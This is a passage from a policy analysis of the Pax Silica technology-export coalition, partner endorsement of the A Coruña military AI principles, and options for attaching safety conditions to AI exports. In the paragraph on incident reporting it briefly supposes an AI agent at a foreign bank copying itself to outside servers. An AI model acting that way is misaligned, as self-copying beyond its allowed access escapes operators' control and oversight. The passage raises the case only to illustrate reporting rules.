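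The National listed 21 members on 25 June 2026. Excluding the United States, whose conduct is at issue, and the European Union, which is not a single state, leaves 19 partner states. Twelve of the 19 endorsed the principles.

The newspaper's list omitted Chile, El Salvador and Panama, which ABC Color names as participants. Including them makes 22 partner states, or 24 members with the United States and the EU, which matches the total Helberg announced in June. Chile and Panama endorsed the principles but El Salvador did not, so 14 of the 22 partner states, or 64 per cent, endorsed them.

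| A Coruña principles | Pax Silica partner states, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Endorsed (14) | Australia, Britain, Chile, Finland, Germany, Greece, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden |
| Did not endorse (8) | Argentina, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates |

Counting each EU member state as a separate partner changes the result only a little. Of the 27 member states, 22 endorsed the principles, which brings the total to 31 of 44 partners, or 70 per cent. Later signatories also make little difference. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, although it is unclear which country was the 25th, and Paraguay, the 26th, did not endorse the principles.

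Membership in Pax Silica evidently does not stop a government from accepting principles on military AI. Its partners endorsed the text more than three times as often as other countries did. Of the 170 UN members that were neither the United States nor one of the 22 partners, 31 (18 per cent) endorsed it.

These endorsements do not show that Pax Silica encourages restraint. Many of its members are close American allies that tend to support voluntary texts of this kind, and all seven NATO countries in the table endorsed the principles. Most of the 14 joined the coalition after the summit in Spain, so membership can hardly explain their choice. At least eight partner states had signed the Pax Silica Declaration before the summit, and five of them endorsed the principles.

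The countries that did not endorse the text may have had older reasons. As of March 2024, long before Pax Silica existed, India and Israel had not joined the Political Declaration either.

The count is limited evidence of coexistence, and it covers only partner governments. Both texts are voluntary, so a government could sign both and put all its effort into one. The count does not measure how the State Department divides its time, since the department has to run the coalition as well as belong to it. It also does not show whether partners would trust an American proposal for limits on military AI, because the administration has not offered them one.

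### Putting safety conditions into export packages

Some safety advocates might prefer to use export promotion to advance safety. Foreign buyers want American chips, models and financing, and Washington could make its help conditional on safety measures. For national security reasons, Winter-Levy and Tawil recommend making federal support conditional on customer verification, cybersecurity and measures against chip smuggling. At least one buyer already expects rules of some kind. Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed the Pax Silica Declaration, said it gave his country access to technology "in a very structured way", The National reported.

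Safety testing by Commerce's own centre would be the easiest condition to add. Buyers would face little inconvenience beyond a delay, and most of the burden would fall on the American developer. Unlike an ordinary export control, the condition would therefore affect how careful laboratories are in the United States. But its effect would be limited because companies can also sell abroad without the program's help.

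Incident reporting would require more of the buyer. If an AI agent at a foreign bank began copying itself to outside servers, the bank might have to send its government and Washington a description and the relevant logs within three days. Buyers could object that such reports would reveal their weaknesses to a foreign power. They would have more reason to agree if Washington also had to warn them when an American laboratory found a similar fault. Washington could then offer Beijing the resulting definitions and forms for the planned channel on AI incidents.

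A limit on use would be the closest to arms control and the hardest to obtain. A contract could forbid a buyer from letting a model select targets without a person's approval, but the supplier could enforce this only while the model ran on the supplier's own servers. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* goes further and calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the "military kill chain", the steps that lead from finding a target to attacking it. The Trump administration is unlikely to ask foreign buyers for either kind of limit, since it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let American forces use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

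The main objection to all these conditions is that a seller who fears losing the deal will not insist on them. How serious this is depends on the buyer's alternatives. Suppose a ministry would gain $100 million, net of the price, from an American package and $80 million from a Chinese one. It would accept American conditions that cost it up to $20 million, but would buy from China if they cost more. Cheap loans and faster licences make the American package more valuable, so promotion itself creates some room for conditions, while better Chinese products reduce that room.

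The United States has wide room to impose conditions on sales of the most advanced chips, and Qatar accepted access rules and customer checks to get them. It has much less room where a free Chinese model would meet the buyer's needs. Winter-Levy and Tawil note that the exports program has to compete in markets where China is a credible alternative, which are also where governments most want to hedge between Washington and Beijing. Conditions would be hardest to impose in those markets.

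Negotiators also do not know exactly how much a buyer would accept. Their superiors can count signed deals but not prevented accidents, so negotiators may give up a condition that the buyer would have tolerated. Publishing the same conditions for every buyer in advance would make them harder to give up. Congress did this for nuclear exports in 1978 and kept the rule for three decades before making an exception for India.

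The administration insists on conditions when it takes a danger seriously. Its November 2026 chip rule makes sales to Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries harder, to keep computing power from Chinese companies. Fear of losing deals is therefore probably not the main reason the export program has no explicit conditions on loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Officials seem to worry less about those dangers than about China, and advocates of such conditions would have to change that before arguing about contract details. Cyberattacks are the best place to start, because the administration already asks developers for early access to their models to check for that risk.

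### Whom safety advocates could approach

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Such a request could go to several parts of the government, which have different powers and reasons to act on it.

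Congress is the most promising audience for advocates who want conditions on exports, but at least while this administration lasts, partner governments are more promising for those who want principles on military AI.

Arms control officials are the natural partners for research on verification. DiNanno says he wants agreements that are verifiable and enforceable, and researchers could help meet that requirement by showing a reliable way to check a data centre. The two groups could also work together on Trump's proposal to use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons. But arms control officials have no known instruction to seek limits on AI and no visible part in the talks with China, so researchers could spend years developing methods for negotiations that never begin. Some of this work still has to start early because good verification methods take a long time to develop, but it is unlikely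 to produce an agreement by itself.

The case for approaching economic officials is that they have the president's support and regular contact with about two dozen governments. The San Francisco Declaration also proposes a working group on AI security and resilience. Tulsa Today lists nine partner governments that signed the declaration, and five of them had endorsed the A Coruña principles, so a proposal on incident reporting would probably find some support there.

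The case against taking requests to these officials is that they are supposed to remove rules that slow sales. They might welcome a safety label that attracts buyers but resist any test strict enough to keep an American model off the market. Advocates could start with requests about cyberattacks and infrastructure, the dangers Helberg acknowledges. Requests about what goes into an export package should go to Commerce, which makes that decision.

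Congress can write conditions into law and fund the staff to apply them. It has also overruled the president on the State Department's budget. For the 2026 fiscal year, it provided $50.07 billion for diplomacy, foreign aid and related programs after rescissions (cancellations of earlier funding), more than five times the president's request, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). His 2027 request is 29.1 per cent below what Congress provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*.

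The Senate's appropriations committee has also called for a State Department strategy on Pax Silica, Bureaucracy Times reports. Advocates could ask senators to have that strategy cover safety testing and incident reporting. They could also ask for separate staffing figures for the economic and arms control offices, which would help show whether one has grown at the other's expense.

However, Congress's support for the department's budget shows little interest in arms control. A House bill would add only about $3 million to the president's 2027 request for the functional bureaus. A committee's request for a strategy is also weaker than a law, which can take years to pass. Congress has also been an unreliable ally of arms control. It created an independent arms control agency in 1961, but a hostile Senate committee chairman later helped close it.

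Partner governments can support the next summit on military AI, in Nairobi in April 2027, or raise safety in Pax Silica's working groups without waiting for the United States. But Just Security notes that, without the United States, no major military power is strongly engaged in the summit process, and that much of the world's AI technology comes from American companies. Partners can set rules for their own forces and for what they buy, but they cannot make the United States or China accept limits.

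Advocates who choose this route also need to find out who makes the decisions. When the EU joined Pax Silica, a committee of the member states' ambassadors authorised the European Commission to go ahead in early June 2026. According to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026), the European Parliament had not debated it and no impact assessment had been published. Lobbying members of the Parliament would probably have had little effect on that decision, and national governments would have been a better target.
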